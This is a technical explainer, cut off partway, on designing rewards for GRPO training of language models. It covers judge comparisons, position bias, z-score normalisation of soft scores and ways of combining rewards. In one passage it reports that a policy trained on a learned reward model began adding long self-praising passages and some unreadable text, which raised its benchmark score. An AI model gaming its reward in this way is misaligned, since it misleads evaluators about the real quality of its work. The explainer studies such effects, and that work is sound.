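In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) picked one response at random from each group as the reference and compared the others with it. A response that beat the reference got +1, and any other response got −1. They used these rewards directly as advantages, without subtracting the group's mean.

A response's reward, averaged over all possible references, is twice its win rate minus 1. Using one random reference therefore estimates the reward from comparing every pair; it needs fewer comparisons but adds noise. The noise can be severe. If the best response is the reference, all the others get −1, and the update makes even the second-best response less likely.

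Jia and colleagues limited this problem by discarding any group of 16 responses in which at least 13 received the same reward. With random references, this rule would discard roughly two groups in five even if the judge were perfectly consistent, and only after the policy had written the responses. In the remaining groups, a response that narrowly beats the reference still gets the same reward as one that is far better.

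The experiment started from Qwen3-32B-Base, a model with no instruction training, and compared this method with GRPO using a learned reward model. On a private set of writing prompts, a separate reward model scored the starting model 1.23, the policy trained with the learned reward model 2.83, and Writing-Zero 3.84. Having the judge vote twice raised Writing-Zero's score only to 3.86.

The policy trained with the learned reward model scored higher than Writing-Zero on the public WritingBench (8.87 against 8.29), but some of its text had become unreadable. It also added long passages praising its own work, which averaged 417 units of length, compared with 58 for Writing-Zero.

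Writing-Zero's judge picked the preferred text in 57.5% and 54.8% of pairs on two private tests, while the learned reward model picked it in 64.7% and 62.8%. The judge still trained the better writer, so accuracy on a fixed set of pairs was a poor guide to which reward would work better in training. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the result does not show that comparisons alone made the difference.

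The advantage was smaller when both methods started from a model that could already write well, with scores of 3.93 and 3.69. In a human evaluation of 166 cases, the policy trained with comparisons was better in 28, worse in 18 and equal in 120. The difference between 28 and 18 could easily be chance.

### A fixed set of references

Writing-Zero's policy writes its own references, so they improve as it does. A fixed reference, or *anchor response*, as Reflection used for Beam, avoids chance variation in reference quality but must be neither too weak nor too strong. In *Writing-RL* (2025), the policy soon beat weak references almost every time, so it stopped improving. Against very strong references, it won too rarely early in training.

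*Tournament Style RL*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses several references of different quality. Before training, the method collects a small set of answers and ranks them. During training, the judge compares each new response with every reference, and the reward is the share of those comparisons the response wins:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{references beaten by } i}{m}$$

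With five references, a group of 16 replies needs 80 comparisons. A weak reply might beat one reference and get a reward of 0.2, while a strong one might beat four and get 0.8. A single wrong verdict changes the reward by 0.2, whereas with one reference it would reverse the reward. But two replies that beat the same number of references tie, and once the policy learns to beat all five, every reply gets the same reward.

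According to its lay summary, the method clearly outperformed existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs blind agreed. The summary gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

Fixed references also make the reward useful for tracking progress. When responses are compared only with one another, the average win rate is 50% however good the policy becomes, and *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) warns that its tournament rewards cannot show whether training has converged. For this reason, *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark, compares every new system with the same 20 reference systems, using 1,400 judgments per evaluation. The scores remain comparable as long as the references and the judge stay the same.

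### The whole group at once

OpenPipe's *RULER*, a reward function for training agents, shows the judge the whole group of attempts in one call. The judge explains its view of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 1, and GRPO uses these scores directly as rewards. In OpenPipe's example, three attempts at a joke about computers get 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Unlike ranks, scores can show that two attempts are close and a third is much worse.

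RULER reduces the amount of text the judge reads as well as the number of calls. When the judge compares every pair in a group of 16, it reads each response 15 times, or 30 times if it judges each pair in both orders. With RULER, it reads each response once, and the software removes any opening text that the responses share.

However, one poor judgment can distort every reward in the group, with no other comparison to correct it. OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight because very large groups can confuse the judge. It reports that models trained with RULER slightly outperformed models trained with hand-written reward functions on three of four tasks. OpenPipe developed RULER and ran these tests itself, and they do not show how RULER compares with judging pairs.

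### When a Bradley–Terry fit helps

A Bradley–Terry fit can improve on the win-rate ranking only when responses face different opponents, so it cannot help when the judge compares every pair or uses the same references for every response. Opponents differ when the replies are compared in a circle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and A beats D. B and C each win one of their two comparisons, so their win rates are equal. But B lost to a reply that won both its comparisons, while C's only win was over a reply that lost both. With the penalty for large strengths set to $\lambda = 1$, the fitted strengths are 0.60 for A, 0.08 for B, −0.08 for C and −0.60 for D. B is only slightly ahead of C because four verdicts are little evidence.

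*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bradley–Terry fit because its schedule deliberately compares some responses more often than others. As soon as the policy finishes a response, the judge compares it with the best, the median and the worst of the responses so far. A group of eight takes at most 18 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and a group of 16 would take 42 instead of 120. The judge can also start before the policy has finished the whole group.

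This schedule compares the best response so far with every new response, but it may compare an ordinary response with only its first three opponents. A raw win rate would therefore depend partly on the schedule. The Bradley–Terry fit accounts for the opponents' strengths, and the method then rescales the fitted scores so that the lowest reward in the group is 0 and the highest is 1.

The tasks were mathematics and science problems with checkable answers, and the judge compared responses only when all those in a group were right or all were wrong. Across six benchmarks, the policy averaged 53.9 when trained with the uneven schedule and the fit, 53.5 with every pair compared and plain win rates, and 46.3 without a judge. Training with the fit used fewer comparisons without an apparent loss, but Zhou and colleagues changed the schedule and the scoring together, so the result does not show how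 much the fit itself contributed.

### Position bias

All these designs depend on verdicts that can change when the two responses swap order. *BayesJudge* (2026) measured this *position bias* by showing three judges pairs of summaries in both orders. The table covers the pairs on which a judge's verdict changed with the order. In the remaining cases, not listed, the change followed no clear pattern.

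| Judge | Pairs affected | Chose the first summary both times | Chose the second summary both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 |

The direction of the bias varies. Jia and colleagues found that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the first response higher about 60% of the time. The bias can also be large enough to make a benchmark score meaningless. When Xu and colleagues, who developed Rubric-ARM, reversed the order of the responses in every pair in an instruction-following test, one existing judge's score changed by 46.2 points.

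The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality. Responses in GRPO usually are, because the same policy wrote them.

The most direct remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and add the scores, as ArenaRL does. If the judge always adds half a point to whichever response comes first, each response gets the half point once and the bias cancels. SERL already judged each pair four times, so swapping the order for half of those judgments required no extra ones. When Ou and colleagues removed the swapping, the model came to favor the second response as it learned to judge, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 59.9% to 54.0%.

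Choosing the order at random also adds no computation, and both Zhou and colleagues and Xu and colleagues do this during training. Random order stops the bias from favouring any response on average, but it does not correct individual verdicts. It works best when each response takes part in many comparisons, since a response compared with only one reference may still win or lose because of where it appeared.

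In designs with a single reference, a developer can instead use the same order for the whole group of replies to each prompt, for example by always showing the reference first. If the judge adds half a point to whichever response comes second, every reply gains half a point, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. This works for graded scores, but if the judge returns only wins and losses, a strong bias can make every reply win, which leaves GRPO no difference in reward to learn from. In NVIDIA's circle, the bias cancels in a similar way because each response appears once in each position.

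A Bradley–Terry fit can also estimate the bias, as *DIAL* (2026) explains, by including the order as an extra term:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid i \text{ shown first}) = \sigma(s_i - s_j + b)$$

With $b = 0.41$, the first of two equally good replies wins 60% of the time. Fitting $b$ together with the strengths keeps this advantage out of the rewards, but only if the order varies. If the judge compared two replies and always saw A before B, the fit could not separate the difference in their strengths from the advantage of coming first.

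## What does z-score normalisation do to soft scores?

GRPO trains a model on the differences between the scores in a group. Its original version also divides those differences by their standard deviation, which turns every score into a *z-score*. This has little effect when rewards are only 0 or 1, but it can have a large effect on *soft scores* such as 0.73, because it can magnify a difference between two responses that appears only in the third decimal place.

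### A soft score from one question

In the experiments of Su and colleagues, a language model acts as a verifier. It reads the question, a reference answer and the last line of a response, and outputs 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The binary reward is this output. The soft score uses the same formula as for rubric criteria, $P(1)/(P(0)+P(1))$, where $P(1)$ and $P(0)$ are the verifier's probabilities for the two outputs. If it gives 1 a probability of 0.60 and 0 a probability of 0.20, with the rest on other words, the soft score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. This measures the verifier's confidence that the answers match, not how much of the answer is right.

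The 2025 preprint of Su and colleagues used a slightly different rule, which gave $P(1)$ if the verifier output 1 and $1 - P(0)$ if it output 0. In the example, the response would earn 0.60 for a verdict of "correct" but 0.80 for "incorrect". The 2026 conference version removes this oddity by dividing by the total probability.

### Turning scores into z-scores

A z-score is the distance of a score from the mean, measured in standard deviations:

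$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - \mu)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the $n$ scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If all the scores are equal, $\sigma$ is zero and the formula is undefined. Standard GRPO software then sets every z-score to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, so the responses produce no update.

Suppose four responses have soft scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Their mean is 0.75, so they differ from it by 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. The average squared difference is 0.0125, and its square root is 0.112. Dividing each difference by 0.112 gives z-scores of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

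Now suppose the scores are 0.753, 0.751, 0.749 and 0.747. The mean is still 0.75, but the standard deviation is only 0.00224. The z-scores are again 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

Dividing by the standard deviation is useful because it removes the judge's scale, just as subtracting the mean removes its offset. If a more cautious judge halved all the differences between scores, the z-scores would stay the same.

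Z-score normalisation makes tiny differences in score count as much as large ones, even if the tiny differences are random. In an extreme case, one response in a group of 16 scores 0.701 and the others score 0.700. The first gets a z-score of 3.87, the highest possible in a group of that size, and would get the same z-score if it had scored 1.0.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the problem using a simple model in which each score is a response's true quality plus random error. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.02. It then accounts for about 3% of the score variance in a group of responses whose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.11, but 80% in a group where that standard deviation is only 0.01. Normalisation gives both groups the same weight in the update.

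The division doesn't worsen the order of the responses, however. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes independent, normally distributed errors and considers a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group's mean. In a large group, its advantage has the correct sign 84% of the time if the errors are as large as the true differences, and 63% if they are three times as large. The division doesn't affect these probabilities; it only changes how much an advantage with the wrong sign changes the policy.

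Soft scores also remove an accidental safeguard of binary rewards. If a policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight contain only correct answers. With binary rewards, these groups produce no update. With soft scores, the verifier might score the eight correct answers between 0.995 and 0.999, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would turn these small differences into a full-sized update.

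### Two responses always get +1 and −1

With two responses, each score's distance from the mean is half the gap between the two scores, and so is the standard deviation, so the better response always gets +1 and the worse one −1. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 produce the same update as 0.99 and 0.01.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, use this to connect GRPO with pairwise preferences. For groups of two, and if there are no ties, the quantity that GRPO maximises (apart from the penalty for drifting) is

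$$2\,P(\text{new response beats old response}) - 1$$

where the new response comes from the policy after the update and the old one from the policy before it. Up to constants, this is also the objective of Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains directly on pairwise preferences. A judge may score each response without ever seeing the other, but normalisation still turns its two scores into a comparison.

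Larger groups keep some information about spacing. The four replies to the patient that scored 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 get z-scores of 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07, so the best reply is still well above the others. Normalisation removes the overall size of the differences.

### Normalising within a group or a batch

A training step uses a *batch* of many prompts, and developers can compute the mean and standard deviation over each prompt's group or over the whole batch. GRPO uses the group, while Su and colleagues used the batch in their preprint. The table applies both methods to the two groups from the example, treating them as a whole batch.

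| Soft scores | z-scores within the group | z-scores within the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.90, 0.63, −0.63, −1.90 |
| 0.753, 0.751, 0.749, 0.747 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 0.04, 0.01, −0.01, −0.04 |

Both groups share the batch's standard deviation of 0.079, so the second group now has almost no influence. A judge's overall scale still doesn't matter.

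Subtracting the batch's mean can cause a different problem by adding noise to each update. Suppose the replies to an easy question score 0.95 and 0.85, and the replies to a hard one score 0.35 and 0.25. The batch's mean is 0.60, so both replies to the easy question get positive z-scores and both replies to the hard one get negative z-scores. Over many samples, the better reply to each question still gains on the worse one despite the noise. Developers can avoid the problem by subtracting the mean of each question's group of replies and dividing by the batch's standard deviation.

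### What Su and colleagues found

Su and colleagues tested soft scores on college exam questions from 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, had to write its own answers. Before training, it answered 15.0% of the 6,000 test questions correctly.

The two verifiers were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 160,000 of the larger model's verdicts. The three training algorithms were REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method; RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt from each response's reward; and GRPO. The table shows accuracy after training.

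| Algorithm | Text matching, binary | 7B verifier, binary | 7B verifier, soft | 72B verifier, binary | 72B verifier, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2% | 27.3% | 31.2% | 26.6% | 30.3% |
| RLOO | 26.3% | 28.1% | 30.0% | 28.4% | 30.6% |
| GRPO | 22.6% | 25.0% | 30.3% | 25.5% | 27.0% |

Soft scores did better than binary ones in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.3 points. With 6,000 questions, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so random variation in the questions is unlikely to explain the pattern. The 72-billion-parameter model that graded the test had also either provided the training rewards or taught the smaller verifier. This favours both verifiers over text matching, but it doesn't obviously favour soft scores over binary ones.

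The advantage was less consistent in the preprint, which tested REINFORCE++ instead of GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy was 29.0% with soft scores and 29.1% with binary ones. With the larger verifier, soft scores did worse, at 28.8% against 30.3%. On school mathematics, soft and binary rewards did about equally well with every algorithm. Su and colleagues suggest that matching mathematical answers is easy enough for the verifier to be almost certain, in which case its soft scores are close to 0 or 1.

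Z-score normalisation cannot fix a soft score that ranks a wrong answer above a correct one, because it keeps the answers in the same order. The preprint also reports results for a score with this problem, word overlap, which divides the number of words an answer shares with the reference by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If the reference is "increased blood pressure", the wrong answer "decreased blood pressure" shares two of four words and scores 0.5, while the correct answer "hypertension" scores 0. With this reward, accuracy on the exam questions was only 16.6% to 21.4%, compared with 24.2% to 26.3% for the binary text match.

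The verifier's quality mattered more than the choice between soft and binary scores. When Su and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model without the extra training as the verifier, accuracy fell to 10.9% with REINFORCE and 0.3% with RLOO, both below the untrained policy. They explain that small models can be underconfident and give correct answers very low probabilities. With GRPO, however, the same verifier led to 27.1% accuracy, about the same as the 72-billion-parameter one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may have helped by spreading out scores that were too close together but roughly in the right order. Low scores alone cannot explain the difference, since RLOO also subtracts a baseline, but the algorithms differ in other ways too.

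The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of normalisation itself. According to the preprint, every run used z-scores. According to the conference version, normalising over the batch brought no clear gain, but neither version includes a comparison of results with and without it. The REINFORCE and RLOO accuracies are the same in both versions.

These tasks also have reference answers, which average about four words for the exam questions. On open-ended tasks, a judge has no short reference answer to compare responses with, so its soft scores may contain much more error.

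### Does the division give some prompts too much weight?

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised GRPO for dividing by the group's standard deviation. When almost all the responses to a question are right, or almost all are wrong, the standard deviation is small and the division enlarges the update. The paper calls this a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard questions get more weight than the training objective gives them. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean.

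For binary rewards, the distortion is moderate. If a share $p$ of the responses is correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of GRPO's update on a prompt is proportional to this standard deviation. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so its update is proportional to $p(1-p)$. Evenly split groups have the most influence under both methods. With eight responses per group, an evenly split group gets 2.3 times the update of a group with one correct response under Dr. GRPO, and 1.5 times under GRPO.

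The two methods also differ in what they maximise. Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate, while GRPO maximises an arcsine-based transformation of it, which gives more weight to improvements near 0% and 100%. Raising the success rate on a question from 5% to 10% counts nearly twice as much as raising it from 50% to 55%. A developer might reasonably want this emphasis on hard questions, but it applies equally to questions that the policy has almost mastered.

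Dividing by the standard deviation can change the relative weight of two groups far more with soft scores than with binary rewards. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that with binary rewards and groups of up to 16, the standard deviation of a mixed group is always between 0.24 and 0.5. The division therefore cannot change the relative weight of two mixed groups by more than a factor of about two. With soft scores, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily small. In the earlier example, the division multiplied the score differences in one group by 9 and in the other by 447.

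In a recommendation example from *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), the reward is the share of people who named the item the model recommends. If only one response in a group recommends an item that anyone named, z-score normalisation gives that response the same advantage whether 1 or all 40 people named the item. One training run with these rewards eventually diverged, but another, which also controlled response length, trained normally. The paper therefore treats this 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

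Dividing by the standard deviation can change which answer the policy learns to give. *AlphaBet* (2026), a project on forecasting events, analyses this effect for rewards that score probabilities. Suppose it rains on 90% of days with a certain weather pattern, the policy's forecasts cluster around 90%, and the reward falls with the square of the error. Without the division, a rainy day gives slightly higher forecasts a small advantage, while a dry day gives them a large disadvantage. The effects of nine rainy days and one dry day cancel out, so the forecasts stay at 90%. With the division, each day has an equally large effect, and because rainy days are more common, the forecasts climb towards 100%.

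### Evidence for and against the division

The tests of Dr. GRPO used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and binary rewards for mathematics. Dr. GRPO kept responses from growing steadily longer and made incorrect ones much shorter, while preserving accuracy. But it removed both GRPO's division by the standard deviation and its division by response length, which had reduced the penalty on long wrong answers. The shorter responses probably come mostly from removing the division by length, so they are weak evidence against dividing by the standard deviation.

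In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to set the step size, since optimisation can safely take larger steps where the objective curves less. They prove that, with binary rewards and a simplified policy, the curvature for each prompt is at most proportional to the variance of its rewards. The division therefore gives larger steps to prompts with less curvature. Under further assumptions, including that updates for different prompts don't interfere, they prove that GRPO converges faster with the division if the standard deviations average less than 0.4.

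Their experiments partly support this. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics, the three methods performed equally well at first. After 300 steps, dividing by the group's standard deviation scored higher than subtracting only the mean, by about 3 points on easy questions and 7 points on hard ones. It also scored higher than dividing by the batch's standard deviation. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions, the three methods performed about equally well at the end of training.

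The argument doesn't transfer easily to soft scores. With binary rewards, a small standard deviation means the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. With soft scores, it may only mean that the judge gives similar scores to very different responses, which doesn't justify a larger step.

In other comparisons with binary rewards, removing the division by the standard deviation had little effect. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports no clear advantage or disadvantage. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% with standard GRPO and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs with Dr. GRPO. The average gain of about 1 point is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs.

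Dropping the division doesn't remove every bias, either. With binary rewards, a group provides a training signal only if it contains both right and wrong responses. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time, mixed groups of eight responses average 18% correct. The group's mean is then too high a baseline, so correct responses to hard questions get too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this bias occurs with or without the division.

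*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports the most relevant test for open-ended tasks. The paper trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts without checkable answers, using rewards from a learned reward model, and used GPT-4o to judge the results.

| Training | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 7.1% |
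| GRPO with the division | 48.7% | 61.1% |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 68.1% |

When the reward included a bonus for responses unlike the others in the group, removing the division also improved AlpacaEval scores, by 3.5 or 5.3 points depending on how the bonus measured difference. Removing it had no effect on mathematics with binary rewards. The model of quality plus error predicts this pattern, since only the learned rewards contain small, noisy differences. However, the learned reward came from a trained network rather than a judge's probabilities, so the size of the effect could differ for soft scores.

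### Other ways to scale the scores

If developers subtract only the mean, groups with small score differences produce small updates, so the judge's scale matters again. A judge that scores every response between 0.7 and 0.8 produces much smaller updates than one that uses the whole range. Common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a scaling factor that applies to all prompts, but they cannot correct for a judge that uses a narrow range on some prompts and a wide one on others.

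A floor on the standard deviation is a compromise:

$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\max(\sigma, \sigma_{\min})}$$

Groups with a standard deviation above $\sigma_{\min}$ get ordinary z-scores, and the others get smaller updates. A developer could choose $\sigma_{\min}$ by measuring how much the judge's scores vary when it scores the same response several times. GRPO software often adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which prevents division by zero but does little to limit noise.

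Ranks go in the opposite direction. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, discard the scores and keep only their order. The best response in a group of $G$ gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them:

$$A_i = 2 - (\text{rank}_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

The best response has rank 1. The table compares the methods on the two earlier groups and on a third, in which one response is far better than three nearly equal ones.

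| Soft scores | Mean only | z-score | z-score with a floor of 0.05 | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.15, 0.05, −0.05, −0.15 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 |
| 0.753, 0.751, 0.749, 0.747 | 0.003, 0.001, −0.001, −0.003 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 0.06, 0.02, −0.02, −0.06 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 |
| 0.90, 0.500, 0.499, 0.498 | 0.30, −0.10, −0.10, −0.10 | 1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58 | 1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 |

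In the third group, the three weaker responses get almost the same z-score. Using ranks instead makes the second response more likely and strongly penalises the fourth, although the two scores differ by only 0.002.

Choi and colleagues argue that ranks suit learned reward models because these models are trained on comparisons, so they learn which response is better more reliably than how much better it is. They used ranks to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with eight responses per prompt, and had GPT-5 compare the results with those of ordinary GRPO. At the end of training, with a sampling temperature of 0.5, the rank-trained models won 54% to 58% of comparisons on summaries and 50% to 56% on chat. They also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

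Part of this speed may come from larger updates. In groups of eight, the average squared advantage is 1 with z-scores and 1.71 with ranks, so a typical advantage is about 31% larger. Choi and colleagues link the larger updates to both faster learning and faster drift from the starting model. A GRPO run with a correspondingly higher learning rate would show how much the ranks contribute.

No scaling method can recover a distinction that the scores have lost. When Reflection tried using a judge's preference probabilities as rewards for its Beam model, the probabilities saturated during training, so responses that were little or no better received nearly the maximum reward.

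### Predicting how fast the reward grows

The standard deviation also helps to predict how much a policy will gain from training. In its report on Beam, Reflection gives this equation for the average reward $R$:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

Here $t$ is training time, $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training set-up. GRPO raises the log-probability of each response roughly in proportion to its z-score. The average reward then grows in proportion to

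$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i\,(r_i - \mu) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma} = \sigma$$

By this reasoning, the reward grows 50 times as fast for the group with scores from 0.60 to 0.90 as for the group with scores from 0.747 to 0.753. Without dividing by $\sigma$, growth would be proportional to $\sigma^2$, and the ratio would be 2,500. In both cases, growth slows as the responses become more alike.

Reflection estimated the constant from a single run and used it to predict the gain in each part of the reward across 318 training runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. Predictions based only on the best reward among several samples from the starting model, which is roughly the most that training can reach, had a correlation of 0.46.

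The equation should be less accurate for a noisy judge, because the standard deviation then includes random error that the policy cannot learn to produce. In the earlier example, where the true spread is 0.01 and the error is 0.02, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.022, and the reward would grow only a fifth as fast as the equation predicts.

Reflection uses a similar equation for individual habits, such as adding unnecessary markdown. If a share $\pi$ of the responses shows the habit, and these responses score $g$ standard deviations above the others in their groups, the log-odds $L$ of the habit change at a rate of

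$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

The habit spreads if $g$ is positive and fades if $g$ is negative. A rare habit spreads slowly at first, because few groups contain it. At the same $g$, the log-odds of a habit found in 1% of responses grow about a ninth as fast as those of a habit found in 10%. Reflection can measure $\pi$ and $g$ from a few dozen scored groups before training. It used the resulting forecasts to design filters and reward changes to suppress unwanted habits, including markdown and formulaic structure.

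## How are rewards on different scales combined?

Developers often combine a judge's score with other rewards, such as bonuses for brevity, correct formatting or variety. These bonuses can vary much more or much less than the judge's scores. The reward that varies most can then determine which responses become more likely, even if the developers meant it to be minor.

### Three ways to add a brevity bonus

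Suppose four replies to the patient with the burning stomach have quality scores of 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74. A program adds a bonus of 1 to any reply under 200 words, and only replies 2 and 4 are that short.

| Reply | Quality | Bonus | Raw sum | z-scores, equal weights | z-scores, bonus weighted 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1 | 1.78 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
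| 3 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 | −1.45 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 1 | 1.74 | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Order, best first | | | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

In the raw sum, the bonus determines the order because it differs by 1 between replies, while quality differs by at most 0.06. Multiplying the bonus by 0.1 would leave the order unchanged. Quality would determine the order only if the bonus were worth less than 0.02.

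As z-scores, the quality scores become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the brevity bonuses become −1, 1, −1 and 1. With equal weights, the bonus lifts reply 2 above reply 1, but reply 4 stays below reply 1 because its quality score is much lower. With a weight of 0.1 on the bonus, the replies rank in order of quality.

The right order depends on how much quality the developer would give up for brevity. A weight on the raw scores fixes this trade-off in points of quality, as in NVIDIA's length adjustment for Nemotron 3 Nano. With z-scores, the trade-off depends on how spread out the scores in the group are. Equal weights make brevity worth 0.045 points of quality in this example, but it would be worth 0.22 points if the four quality scores were 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60.

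### Add first or normalise first?

Let $r_{i,k}$ be the score of response $i$ on reward $k$, and $w_k$ the weight of that reward. Standard GRPO adds the rewards first, which gives each response a total of $\sum_k w_k\, r_{i,k}$, and then converts the totals to z-scores. The alternative is to normalise each reward with its own mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ and then add:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{i,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

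Adding the rewards before normalizing them keeps responses in the order of their raw sums. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, points out that a reward with high variance can then dominate the advantage, even if the other rewards have substantial weights. *BalCapRL* (2026), a method for training image-captioning models, proves that adding first also loses information about how much each reward contributed to the total. With equal weights, a caption that scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two rewards gets the same advantage as one that scores 0.1 and 0.9, which may be what a developer who chose the weights carefully wants.

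The best-known method that normalises rewards before adding them is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) developed at NVIDIA. It computes a z-score for each reward within the group, adds the weighted z-scores, and normalises the totals over the whole batch. Each group's totals already average zero, so the last step only rescales them, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards.

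Liu and colleagues start with a group of two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response earns neither reward, GRPO gives the two responses advantages of −1 and +1 whether the other earns one reward or both, as it does for any two responses with different total rewards. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −1 and +1 if the other response earns one reward and −2 and +2 if it earns both, so it reinforces a response that earns both more strongly.

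Normalising each reward before adding them can still lose distinctions between responses. In another of the paper's examples, two responses earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. All three have a total of 1, so GRPO gives them zero advantage. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because the z-scores are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for the first reward and the opposite for the second, so they cancel. The paper says that GDPO's advantages would not be zero, but that is true only of the separate z-scores before they are added.

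GDPO separates responses with equal totals when one of them met a rarer criterion. Suppose only reply A mentions black stools, replies B and C suggest heat for the back pain, and reply D does neither. GRPO gives A, B and C the same advantage, while GDPO gives A 0.73, B and C 0.42 each, and D −1.58. This helps if the rare criterion matters, but GDPO would also score a reply higher for meeting a rare criterion that is trivial.

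### What GDPO achieved

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Over five runs, GDPO typically raised both rewards higher than GRPO did. Removing only GRPO's division by the standard deviation improved correctness about as much as GDPO did, but the model failed to learn the format.

In the mathematics experiments, models were rewarded for accuracy and for staying within a length limit. GRPO's accuracy reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising. GDPO's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was up to 6.3% higher than GRPO's with one model and 2.3% higher with another, and more of its responses were short.

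Programs could check all these rewards, so the experiments do not show how GDPO handles a noisy judge. *Tournament-GRPO* provides some outside evidence by comparing GDPO with GRPO on research reports that a judge scored with rubrics. GDPO trailed GRPO with explicit rubric scores by 40.6 to 42.8 after one pass through the training data, but led by 50.7 to 41.2 after the second. Scores in that paper sometimes differ by more than 7 points between similar settings, so part of GDPO's final lead may be chance.

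Other projects also normalize each reward before adding them, but without the batch step. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) combines four rewards, including format and similarity to a reference answer. The rewards have different scales, so it converts each one to a z-score within each group, then adds the z-scores with weights of 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8.

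Neither normalisation nor weights may be enough if one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues found that the policy often pursued the easy reward even when its weight was low. They recommend making the easy reward conditional on the hard one:

$$r_{\text{easy}}' = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the brevity bonus required a quality score of at least 0.77, only reply 2 would earn it. The raw sum would then rank the replies 2, 1, 3, 4, and a poor reply could no longer outrank a better one by being short.

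### How normalising changes the weights

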